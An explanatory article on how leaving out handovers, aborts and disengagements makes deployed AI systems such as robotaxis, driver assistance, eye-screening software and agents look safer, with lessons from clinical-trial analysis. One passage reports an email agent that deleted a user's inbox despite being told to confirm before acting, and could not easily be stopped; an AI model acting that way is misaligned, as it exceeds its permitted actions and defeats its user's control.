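# Analysis choices that can make a deployed AI system look safer than it is

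## What is being counted when someone says a deployed AI system is safe?

The safety rate of a deployed AI system is the number of harmful events, such as injury crashes, missed diagnoses or deleted files, divided by the amount of use in which they could have happened. Use is measured in miles, trips, patients or tasks. A rate means little on its own, so analysts compare it with another, usually the same rate for the people or older technology that would otherwise do the work. The hard part is deciding what to count, and an analyst who leaves out the times when the system stopped early or a person had to take over will usually make the system look safer than it is.

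### Four counts and four choices

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes an unusually complete safety comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. That is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Waymo describes such a comparison as "4 simple counts" (crashes and miles for its cars, and crashes and miles for the benchmark) and adds that these counts depend on many decisions about study design. Four of those decisions come up for every deployed AI system.

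The analyst has to decide which episodes to count. An episode is one unit of use, such as a trip, a mile driven, a patient examined, or a task given to a software agent. Waymo's figure covers only miles without a human driver, which suits a claim about driverless cars but not one about everything the company's software has done on public roads.

Suppose a driver grabs the wheel, the automation switches off, and two seconds later the car hits something. Whether that crash is attributed to the automation also depends on how long after the switch-off the analyst keeps counting. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, issued by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report a sufficiently serious crash if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A May 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official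 journal, restates the rule.

The count also depends on how harm is defined. Per million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes that caused an injury, 0.29 in which any vehicle's airbag opened, and 0.01 in which someone was seriously injured or died. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was properly parked. It does so, reasonably, because the police records behind the human benchmark omit such vehicles too, and counting them only for Waymo would bias the comparison against it.

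The choice of comparator can matter as much as anything the system does. Human drivers in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while those in its Phoenix benchmark have 1.95. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. An analyst who compared the San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would report a 66% reduction, where Waymo reports 90%. Waymo avoids this problem by adjusting each city's benchmark to the areas where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. If Waymo did this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68, undoing the correction lowers the overall reduction from 82% to about 74%.

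### Who is driving

The standards body SAE publishes a scale that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Only the boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters much here. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, the person in the driver's seat is not driving when the automated driving features of levels 3 to 5 are on. At the lower levels, that person is still driving while using driver support features, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.

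Level 2, the highest level of driver support, is supervised driver assistance. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls speed and steering while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers using an automated driving system. Automated driving systems under test fall between the two, with a safety driver on board who can step in.

Whether a car is supervised determines whose safety record an analyst is looking at. A supervised car's record reflects both the software and the person watching it, because either may have prevented a crash.

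### When the system stops or someone takes over

A handover is any point at which control or responsibility passes from the AI system to a person or to another system, whether a person or a system starts it. In vehicles, the usual term is disengagement, which happens when either the driver or the system switches off the automated mode. An abort happens when the system stops before finishing its task, whether or not anyone takes over.

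*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation of crash reports sent to NHTSA, quotes an example of a disengagement. A car driving itself through a parking lot, with an operator on board, stopped because another vehicle was backing up. The other vehicle kept coming. The operator took over and reversed by hand, but the other vehicle still hit the front of the car.

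Aborts on the road can leave much less time than that. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reviewed sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot ran into emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot returned control to the driver less than one second before the first impact, which left almost no time to use it. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver had taken evasive action between two and five seconds before the collision.

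An abort is easier to miss in a diagnostic system. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested two programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes, on photographs of 1,716 patients at a German clinic. One program, IDx-DR, returned no grade for 438 of them because the photographs were too poor. In the screening scheme the researchers modelled, those patients go on to an eye doctor, so each abort is also a handover.

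*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the software case, which happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. Yue had tried OpenClaw, an agent that does office chores for its user, on a small "toy" list of emails without trouble. In February 2026 she gave it access to her own email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A count of finished tasks would include the successful trial but not the run that did the damage.

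### Why handovers are seldom random

Discarding interrupted episodes does no harm beyond shrinking the sample if the interruptions are random, because the remaining episodes are then just as hard on average as the discarded ones. But people mostly step in for a reason. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, who described switching it off when they expected it to fail, when it steered erratically, in bad weather and on unusual roads. Some reasons had little to do with danger, such as embarrassment in front of other drivers or enjoyment of driving. The software also sometimes switched itself off, for instance when it detected that the driver was paying too little attention. The interviewees were enthusiasts from online forums, and 91% were men, so the interviews are better evidence of the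 kinds of reason than of how common each one is.

Drivers often take over from automated systems for routine reasons. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They excluded more than 60% of them because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, or because the footage was unclear.

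Wang and Zhou studied stretches in which an assisted car was gaining on the vehicle ahead, and compared the car's approach with a model of how human drivers brake. They measured the approach by "looming", the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. For every 0.01 per second by which looming exceeded the model's prediction, the odds that the assistance would disengage in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing, 78.5% came nearer to a collision, measured in seconds to impact, in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. An analysis that stops at the takeover therefore leaves out the more dangerous part of most of these events.

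Among the eye patients, too, those left without a result were more likely to need a referral. IDx-DR gave no result for 571 people, 438 because their photographs were poor and the rest because photographs were missing. By Poschkamp and colleagues' counts, 130 of the 571 (23%) had retinopathy serious enough to need a referral, compared with 183 of the 1,145 people (16%) whom the program did grade. This is partly because photographs fail for medical reasons. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such programs in clinical use, lists cataracts and small pupils among the causes of unreadable images.

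The evidence is less consistent for software agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and users also interrupted it more often. But among single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when there are very many. Habits also matter, since newcomers to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The number of handovers therefore depends partly on how closely people are watching, and a fall could mean a better agent or a less attentive user.

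This is also why the bias usually, but not always, runs in the same direction. If most of the missing episodes are trips where the driver took over to park, dropping them changes little and could even make the system look slightly worse, so an analyst has to find out what the missing episodes were like.

### Three rates, and who needs which

People tend to call three different quantities "the" safety rate. The *completed-only rate* is the harm per episode among episodes the system finished by itself. The *all-episode rate* is the harm per episode among all episodes the system started, including harm after a handover or an abort. The *system-alone rate* is the harm per episode that would have occurred if nobody had stepped in.

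The car in the parking lot is left out of the completed-only rate because a human operator was driving at the end. The all-episode rate includes it, along with the collision. Calculating the system-alone rate requires working out what would have happened if the operator had done nothing. The other vehicle would probably have hit the car a moment sooner, but no log contains that crash, so the system-alone rate is always an estimate, however good the records are.

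A buyer needs the all-episode rate because anyone who buys a car with driver assistance, or a screening program for a clinic, also gets the interruptions and their consequences. A regulator protecting the public needs it for a similar reason, since a pedestrian is no less injured if the automation switched off a second before the crash. Clinical trials have a comparable rule, intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all patients in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards.

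A developer who wants to remove the human supervisor needs the system-alone rate, and so does a regulator deciding whether to allow it. A good all-episode rate can badly mislead them, because alert safety drivers can give mediocre software an excellent record that will not continue once the drivers are gone.

The completed-only rate also has legitimate uses. A doctor who has a finished grade from an eye-screening program wants to know how often finished grades are wrong, and patients without a grade don't affect that. But it is misleading to present the completed-only rate as the safety of the whole service. How far it can differ from the other two rates depends on how many episodes end in a handover and how dangerous those episodes are.

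### Why nobody has to cheat

A rate can be misleading even when nobody is dishonest, because the easiest records to keep are the ones made while the system is switched on. After a handover, somebody has to collect evidence from other sources, such as a driver's recollection, a police report or a clinic's later notes.

Espeland's tables give an idea of what a simple search would miss. They cover three common types of crash among cars with automated driving systems, and 132 of those crashes happened with a safety driver on board. The system was engaged at impact in 70. In another 42 the driver had deliberately disengaged it. An engineer who searched for crashes with the system engaged would find the 70, in good faith, and report them. (Espeland makes no safety claim from these counts, and many of the crashes consisted of another vehicle hitting the automated one.)

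The gaps are wider for privately owned cars. According to NHTSA, many driver-assistance systems record little about their own use, and a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company with better data links may therefore report more crashes than its rivals because it hears about more of them. The order also does not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles travel, so readers cannot calculate crashes per mile from the public files alone.

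In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general pattern. Companies and regulators collect records to monitor a system or comply with a rule, and someone later uses those records to argue that one system is safer than another. The records may be perfectly accurate for their original purpose, but they weren't designed for that comparison. This is a position paper with no new measurements, though NHTSA gives similar warnings about its own files. Lin and colleagues want operators included in safety studies, because operators usually hold the only full record of miles, logs and failures. But they ask operators to disclose how they defined and collected what they count. They also ask everyone to plan for this before launch, because information about use and failures may be impossible to recover if it isn't gathered at the time.

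## What did clinical trials learn from patients who left their treatment?

Medical researchers faced the problem of interrupted episodes decades before anyone deployed a robotaxi. A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the groups should start out alike. Then some patients stop taking their pills, switch to another treatment or die before treatment begins, and the researchers have to decide where to count them. Patients who leave their treatment are often sicker than those who stay, much as drivers tend to take over when the road gets difficult. Trial statisticians have measured how leaving such patients out of the analysis changes a result, but they still disagree about the remedy.

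### Three ways to count the same patients

In an *intention-to-treat analysis*, a patient assigned to surgery counts as a surgery patient even if they never had the operation. A *per-protocol analysis* is meant to estimate the effect of following the assigned treatment throughout, and its naive version drops everyone who didn't follow it. An *as-treated analysis* groups patients by the treatment they received, regardless of which one they were assigned.

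Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to surgery, which takes a month to arrange, and 100 to drugs, which start at once. Suppose also that the two treatments work equally well. In each group, 10 patients die during the first month and another 10 die later.

| Analysis | Deaths, surgery | Deaths, drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Naive per-protocol | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
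| As-treated | 10 of 90 (11%) | 30 of 110 (27%) |

Ten patients died waiting for an operation. Dropping them nearly halves the death rate for surgery. Moving them to the drug group, on the grounds that they never had surgery, makes surgery look better still, because the same ten deaths now count against its rival. Every death is on file with the right date and cause, and the benefit is still imaginary. (Epidemiologists call the waiting month "immortal time", since nobody who died in it could count as a surgery patient.)

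Both mistakes have counterparts in AI safety. A rate calculated only from completed episodes leaves out interrupted ones, just as a naive per-protocol analysis leaves out patients who left their treatment. An analyst who attributes a crash to the human driver because the driver had just taken over is doing an as-treated analysis. If that crash is also added to the human benchmark, it raises the human crash rate as well as being left out of the software's.

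Intention-to-treat analysis is as old as the modern clinical trial. In the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, the trial researcher Curt Furberg traces it to a 1941 report by Joseph Bell on a whooping cough vaccine. Bell could not force parents to accept the vaccine or stop them from getting another one elsewhere, so he formed two random groups of children, vaccinated a large proportion of one, and compared the whole groups regardless of who had been to the clinic. He knew people would also want to compare vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones, and thought that might be legitimate later if there were enough data to make the two sets comparable.

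### The placebo that seemed to save lives

The best-known evidence that such comparisons go wrong comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that enrolled 8,341 men between 1966 and 1969, all of whom had already had a heart attack. It compared a placebo with five drugs, including clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. After five years, 20.0% of the men assigned to clofibrate had died, against 20.9% of those assigned to the placebo, so the drug did not appear to improve survival.

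But about a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80% of their pills. As *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts, the investigators and others wondered whether clofibrate had helped the men who took it properly, a benefit that the intention-to-treat analysis could have obscured. At first it seemed that it had, because among men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died, compared with 24.6% of the rest.

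The investigators then made the same comparison among the men on placebo, and published it in 1980. Of the 1,813 men who took their placebo reliably, 15.1% died, compared with 28.2% of the 882 who did not. An inert pill can hardly prevent deaths after a heart attack, so the two sets of men must have differed in some other way. The gap of 13 percentage points was about fifteen times the difference in death rates between the clofibrate and placebo groups. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start only reduced the gap to 9.4 points.

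The two placebo subgroups together had a mortality of 19.4%, lower than the 20.9% for everyone assigned to placebo. The subgroups contained 2,695 men, 94 fewer than the full group of 2,789. If both percentages are simple proportions, about 60 of those 94 men died. The adherence analysis had therefore lost some of the trial's sickest patients before it divided the rest by how reliably they took their treatment.

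Other studies found the same pattern. In a later trial of aspirin after a heart attack, which the James Lind Library commentary also describes, mortality among men and women with good adherence was 6.1% on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo. Among those with poor adherence, it was 21.9% on aspirin and 22.0% on placebo. A meta-analysis of other studies found that the odds of death among people who took a placebo faithfully were 0.56 times the odds among people who did not. The ratio for real drugs was almost the same, at 0.55.

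Researchers have offered two main explanations. People who take pills reliably may also look after themselves in other ways, or a patient's health may decline first, causing both the missed pills and the death. Furberg thought the specific reasons remained unclear and listed exceptions, including the high-dose oestrogen group of the Coronary Drug Project, where reliable pill-takers did not do better. In the meta-analysis, people who faithfully took drugs that turned out to be harmful had 2.9 times the odds of dying, although the estimate is imprecise. Removing people who stop can therefore distort a result in either direction, depending on why they stopped and what the treatment was doing to them.

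### Can anyone correct for it?

For decades, many trial researchers took the 1980 paper as proof that nobody could correct for patients' adherence. They reasoned that if a careful team adjusting for 40 characteristics could not make a placebo look inert, only intention-to-treat results deserved trust. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reanalyzed the data to test this. The official tapes had become corrupted in the 1990s, so they used a copy that the trial's chief statistician had kept.

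Murray and Hernán found a flaw in the original team's analysis, which recorded a man's adherence as zero whenever he missed a visit. Men who had missed their previous visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of men who had attended, so this rule classed some dying men as non-adherers just before their deaths. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's last known adherence for up to three missed visits. They also used what the clinics had recorded after the trial began, such as new heart failure, angina, smoking and changes in medication. The original team had this information in 1980 but no suitable method for using it.

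With missed visits handled the new way, the gap in mortality was 11.0 percentage points. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start reduced it to 7.0, and adjusting for what happened to them later reduced it to 2.5. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure ran from -2.1 to 7.0, so the data were compatible with no gap.

A further re-analysis, Murray and Hernán's (2018) *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, took account of when each man died. Its estimates ranged from -0.7 to 4.5 points, depending on the model. The main estimate was almost exactly zero, but its confidence interval ran from -12.2 to 13.2, which includes the original 9.4.

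These results weaken the claim that correction is hopeless, but they are less reassuring about correction in general, because in this case everyone knew the right answer. With a real drug, an analyst who finds a gap of 2.5 points cannot tell whether the drug caused it or the patients differed in some way that nobody measured. The correction also depended on clinics that examined the men every four months, including those who had stopped taking their pills.

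### Harm after the last pill

Trials usually follow benefits and harms by different rules. According to *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (Unkel, Amiri and colleagues, 2018), investigators normally record adverse events (any unfavourable symptom or illness, whether or not the drug caused it) while the patient is on treatment and at one safety visit soon after treatment ends. Serious events after that may be recorded only if someone reports them without being asked.

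Counting only harms that appear during treatment or within a set window afterward is reasonable for a rash or a headache, since a headache six months after the last pill probably has nothing to do with the drug. It works badly if the damage outlasts the treatment, or if people stop because they are already becoming ill and may not be diagnosed until the window has closed.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, became the standard example. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because of APPROVe, a trial of whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier and colleagues (2005) counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events during treatment and for 14 days afterwards. Forty-six patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had such an event, and the rate was 1.92 times as high on rofecoxib.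 The paper also reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which was reassuring to anyone who had taken the drug for less time.

The journal's 2006 correction withdrew the 18-month claim because the statistical test behind it was not the one the paper had described. Critics had also objected to the 14-day limit, and Merck released data on what happened to patients after they stopped treatment. Baron and colleagues (2008), in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, followed patients for at least a year after treatment. They counted 59 patients with an event in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the rate was 1.79 times as high in the rofecoxib group.

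Counting the later events raised the excess from 20 patients to 25, even though the final analysis used a definition of an event that was narrower in most respects. The ratio fell slightly. APPROVe's short window still revealed a danger, but it left out part of the harm and made it harder to see when the risk began and ended.

The difference was larger in two trials that tested rofecoxib in patients with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct how Merck reported the deaths. In July 2001, Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration an on-treatment count of 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo (2.7% and 1.6%). The company's own intention-to-treat analysis from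 that April had found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo (3.2% and 1.1%), so the death rate was about three times as high in the rofecoxib group.

The count limited to time on treatment includes more placebo deaths than the full count, so the two cannot be based on the same data. Part of the difference between them must therefore come from something other than the counting rule, such as a different cut-off date. Still, the regulator received a count with 12 excess deaths when the company already had one with 22.

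An on-treatment window can also count against the new drug. In cancer trials, patients often stay on a drug until their disease gets worse, and investigators stop recording adverse events shortly after that. Unkel and colleagues point out that patients on a drug that holds the disease back for longer are observed for longer, so investigators record more side effects. A simple comparison of the percentage of patients with side effects then favours the drug that controls the disease less well.

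Longer survival can have the same effect even when observation is complete. In an example by Unkel and colleagues, patients on the old treatment face equal daily risks of a side effect and of an event that rules it out, such as death, so half of them eventually have the side effect. The new treatment halves the daily risk of the side effect and cuts the daily risk of the other event by three quarters. The new treatment is safer on both counts, but two thirds of the patients on it eventually have the side effect because more of them live long enough to get it.

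### The case against intention-to-treat

Furberg concluded that intention-to-treat was the safe choice, but its critics say that this reputation comes from studies of benefit. When patients abandon a drug, or people in the comparison group start taking it, the two groups become more alike and any difference between them shrinks. The smaller difference gives a cautious estimate of the drug's benefit, but it understates the drug's harm.

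Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019), in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials*, illustrate this with the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial that compared combined hormone therapy with placebo in women past the menopause. After six years, 58% of the women assigned to hormones and 62% of those assigned to placebo were still following their assignment. In the intention-to-treat analysis, hormone therapy raised the rate of breast cancer by 25%. An analysis that estimated the effect of continuous use, adjusting for who stopped, put the increase at 68%. A woman who planned to take the pills as directed would have good reason to want the higher figure as well as the lower one.

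The contrast is smaller in absolute terms. Over eight years, the estimated increase in the risk of breast cancer was 0.83 percentage points in the intention-to-treat analysis and 1.44 with continuous use. Murray and colleagues recommend that trials report absolute risks as well as ratios, partly for this reason.

Another complaint is that intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, while the patient may want to know the effect of receiving it. In one cancer-screening trial, about 30% of the people invited for a colonoscopy declined. The intention-to-treat result measures the effect of sending invitations to a population with that rate of refusal. A health service might need that result to decide whether to send invitations, provided its own population behaves similarly, but a person deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs to know the effect of the procedure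 itself. The result could also change from one trial to the next merely because more people attended, even if the procedure was the same.

Dilution does the most damage in a *non-inferiority trial*, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. The less closely patients follow their assigned treatment, the easier it is for the new one to pass. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and 10% of patients relapse on the old drug and 16% on the new one. The new drug should fail, because the difference is 6 points. But if 30% of the patients in each group switch to the other drug at the outset, the groups' relapse rates become 11.8% and 14.2%. The difference is then only 2.4 points, and the inferior drug would pass in a large enough trial.

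Claims that an AI system is "at least as safe as a human" have the same structure. If people do much of the work in both arms of a comparison, the results will look similar however safe the software is.

An analysis may also be labelled intention-to-treat when it isn't. The method requires researchers to know all patients' outcomes, including those of patients who left. Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials*, write that many analyses reported as intention-to-treat came from trials that stopped following patients once they left their treatment. In a schizophrenia trial that Murray and colleagues discuss, only 365 of 664 patients completed all their follow-up visits. Analysing the available data by assigned group does not supply the data missing for the other 299.

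### If everybody had adhered

Defenders of per-protocol analysis mostly defend the quantity it is supposed to estimate, not the practice of dropping patients who left their treatment. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins have long distinguished this quantity, which they call the *per-protocol effect*, from the naive analysis. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) restate the distinction in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. The per-protocol effect is the difference in outcomes if everybody had followed the assigned treatment, but it is commonly mistaken for the effect among the people who did follow it.

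In the surgery example, the per-protocol effect is the difference in outcomes if all 200 patients had the operation as planned rather than all 200 taking the drugs. Both scenarios include the ten patients who died waiting for surgery. Deleting them from the surgery group answers neither question, because it compares 90 patients selected for surviving the wait with 100 unselected patients on drugs. To estimate the effect properly, a researcher needs to know why patients departed from the plan and which of those reasons also affected their chances of survival.

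What counts as following a treatment plan also matters. Hernán and colleagues describe a plan under which patients take semaglutide, a diabetes drug, and stop if they have a serious adverse event. A woman who stops because of such an event has followed the plan, but a man who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. An as-treated analysis that ends observation whenever someone stops taking the drug would treat them alike, and would stop observing the woman just when the drug had harmed her.

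Similarly, a robotaxi that pulls over when its sensors fail may be doing what its operating rules require. An analysis that excludes that trip as a departure from normal operation would leave out part of what the company deployed.

### Estimands, and five ways to treat an interruption

These disputes were hard to settle while researchers could report a result without stating exactly what it estimated. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulation across countries, issued an addendum to its statistical guideline called E9(R1). The council asks researchers to define their *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, before they choose a method of analysis. They must specify the patients, the treatments, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in average blood sugar) and how they will handle *intercurrent events*.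 These are events after treatment begins that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. Common examples are stopping treatment, taking an extra drug and dying.

The guideline lists five strategies for handling these events, and the same choices arise when an AI system stops early. Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) work through several of the strategies using real trials in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*.

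Under a *treatment policy* strategy, the researcher keeps measuring patients after an interruption and includes its effects in the result. Drury and colleagues give the example of a diabetes trial comparing semaglutide with placebo, in which doctors could give "rescue" medication to patients whose blood sugar stayed too high. More patients on placebo needed it, so comparing everyone's blood sugar at 26 weeks measures semaglutide plus some rescue medication against placebo plus more of it. Applying this strategy to every interruption gives the effect of being assigned to a treatment, which is what intention-to-treat analysis estimates.

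Under a *hypothetical* strategy, researchers estimate what would have happened without the interruption. In the same diabetes trial, that would be the difference in blood sugar if all patients had stayed on their assigned treatment and nobody had taken rescue medication. Researchers cannot observe what the blood sugar of patients who stopped treatment or needed rescue would have been, so they have to estimate it.

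The *composite* strategy makes the interruption part of the outcome. In a trial of mepolizumab, a drug for nasal polyps, some patients needed surgery. Surgery removes polyps, so a patient could finish with an excellent score even if the drug had failed. Drury and colleagues suggest giving anyone who had surgery the worst possible score, 8. But this penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and choosing a different one would change the estimated effect.

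With a *while on treatment* strategy, the researcher uses only what happened before the interruption. Trials commonly report side effects this way. The rofecoxib counts are an example, though they also included the two weeks after patients stopped the drug. In a cancer trial, the researcher would count infections only until the patient stops the drug.

The *principal stratum* strategy restricts the question to people who would not have had the interruption under either treatment. In a COVID-19 vaccine trial, 30,351 people received at least one dose of vaccine or placebo. The main analysis excluded 941 of them, mostly because they missed the second dose or had it at the wrong time. A principal stratum estimand would cover only people who would have had both doses on time whichever injection they were assigned. This group is not the same as the people who did have both doses, because someone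 who returned on time for a second placebo dose might have stayed at home after a sore arm from the vaccine. No one can tell from the records which people would have done so.

### What is still in dispute

Hernán and colleagues accept the aim of E9(R1) but think that it mixes up questions and methods. Their sharpest criticism is of the while-on-treatment strategy, which they regard as an instruction for handling data with no definite question attached. If one works backwards to find a question, it turns out to be the effect of taking the drug continuously, despite side effects and even if it isn't working. The answer would be right only if those who stopped could expect the same outcomes as those who carried on. Adjustment can sometimes repair this, but not when nearly everyone with side effects stops, because then there are no comparable patients left to learn from. (An automated car that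 always hands over in snow leaves its analysts in the same position.)

They also object to principal strata, because a doctor cannot identify the patients to whom the result applies. They accept hypothetical questions about plans that people could really follow, but see little use in asking what would happen if patients had to continue despite serious harm, or if doctors withheld an available rescue drug. They instead propose first describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, including the rules for stopping, and then deciding what counts as a departure from it.

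Drury and colleagues, all four of whom have financial ties to the drug industry, are more favourable to the guideline. They think it complements the causal methods Hernán uses, and they reject the suggestion that only the effects of assignment and adherence matter. Calling something "adherence" does not settle how to handle rescue drugs or surgery, particularly if the protocol allows them. They point to a mixed approach that counts stopping because of side effects or lack of benefit as a bad outcome. For patients who stop for administrative reasons, it estimates what would have happened if they had continued. This usefully distinguishes a failure of the drug from an unrelated event such as a patient moving house. However, it relies on people recording the reason for stopping honestly, and a company may have an interest in which reason they record.

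Both sides agree that dropping the patients who stopped treatment is not a valid way to find out what the treatment does. Noma (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*, notes that a more elaborate per-protocol estimate is not necessarily closer to the truth than an intention-to-treat estimate, because the two answer different questions, and that a difference between them is not in itself a sign of bias. Murray and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates.

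Official bodies also disagree. Some cancer trials let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their disease worsens. According to Remiro-Azócar and colleagues, Germany's assessment institute, IQWiG, opposes estimates of what would have happened without the switch, because they rest on assumptions nobody can check. Its English counterpart, NICE, accepts that such estimates may be useful, because patients outside the trial could not switch to a drug their health service does not yet offer.

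Drug regulators and the bodies that decide whether a health service should pay for a drug also differ over which safety data they want. Unkel and colleagues report that regulators generally work with on-treatment counts, partly because full follow-up can dilute a harm once patients stop or switch treatment. The funding bodies usually want everything that happened after assignment, but often cannot get it. Many cancer patients join a second trial when their disease progresses. Most trials will not accept someone still enrolled in another, so these patients withdraw from the first, and its investigators stop recording what happens to them.

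## How far can leaving out handed-over episodes move a safety rate?

Leaving out handovers can change a safety rate a great deal even when they are rare, which is easiest to see with round numbers.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An AI system starts 100,000 episodes and finishes 98,000 by itself, of which 98 end in harm. The other 2,000 end in a handover, and harm follows in 60 of them. If nobody had stepped in, 200 of those 2,000 would have ended in harm, though in real life nobody would know this number. People doing the same work without the system cause harm in 1.30 episodes per 1,000.

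| Rate | Calculation | Harm per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Completed-only | 98 of 98,000 | 1.00 |
| Human comparator | given | 1.30 |
| All-episode | 158 of 100,000 | 1.58 |
| System-alone | 298 of 100,000 | 2.98 |

The completed-only rate shows the system causing 23% less harm than people do, while the all-episode rate shows it causing 22% more. Without anyone to step in, it would cause more than twice as much harm as people do. The completed-only rate leaves out 2% of the episodes, but those contain 38% of the harm.

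### How the two numbers combine

Let *r* be the completed-only rate, *h* the share of episodes that end in a handover, and *k* the risk of harm in handed-over episodes divided by the risk in completed ones. In the example, *h* is 0.02. Harm follows 30 in every 1,000 handovers and 1 in every 1,000 completed episodes, so *k* is 30.

The all-episode rate is the average of the two risks, weighted by how common each kind of episode is:

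all-episode rate = (1 − *h*) × *r* + *h* × *k* × *r*

Dividing by *r* gives the ratio of the all-episode rate to the completed-only rate:

ratio = 1 − *h* + *hk*

With the example's numbers, that is 1 − 0.02 + 0.60, or 1.58. The formula simplifies to 1 + *h*(*k* − 1), so the result depends on the share of handovers multiplied by their extra risk.

If *k* is 1, handovers are as safe as other episodes. Two of the 2,000 would end in harm, and both rates would be 1.00. If *k* is below 1, perhaps because the people taking over are very good at preventing harm, leaving handovers out makes the system look worse than it is.

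When harm is rare, though, leaving out handovers can make a system look much safer than it is, but only slightly less safe. If no handover ended in harm, the all-episode rate would be 0.98, so the completed-only rate would overstate the harm by about 2%. If every handover ended in harm, the all-episode rate would be 20.98.

The system loses its apparent lead over people when the ratio exceeds 1.30. Solving 1 + 0.02 × (*k* − 1) > 1.30 gives *k* > 16. At exactly 16, 32 handovers end in harm and the system ties with people, and one more harm puts it behind. If 10% of episodes ended in a handover, the tie would come at a *k* of 4. A bigger lead takes a larger *k* to overturn. With handovers at 2% and people causing harm in 5.00 episodes per 1,000, the system would stay ahead unless *k* exceeded 201. A reader who doesn't know *k* can therefore still calculate how large it must be to reverse the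 claim, and judge whether that is plausible.

A low handover rate is not reassuring by itself, partly because companies can define handovers differently. Suppose 1,200 of the example's 2,000 handovers were routine, like most of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded, and as safe as completed episodes. A company that reclassified them as ordinary use would cut its handover rate from 2% to 0.8%. But the ratio would still be 1.58, because the remaining 800 handovers are the dangerous ones and *k* would rise from 30 to 73.5.

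### Births and operations

Figures for *h* and *k* are hard to find for driver assistance. Wang and Zhou's recordings, which are 20-second clips around takeovers, can't supply them because they leave out the driving in between. Medicine has some real figures.

Since 2012, Oregon birth certificates for hospital births have recorded whether the mother went into labour planning to deliver at home or in a birth centre. *Planned Community Birth and Birth Outcomes* (Granger Howard, Phibbs and colleagues, 2026) used this information to identify 16,328 births that mothers had planned to have outside a hospital. In 2,402 of them, or 14.7%, the mother moved to a hospital for the delivery. Most American states would record these 2,402 births simply as hospital births.

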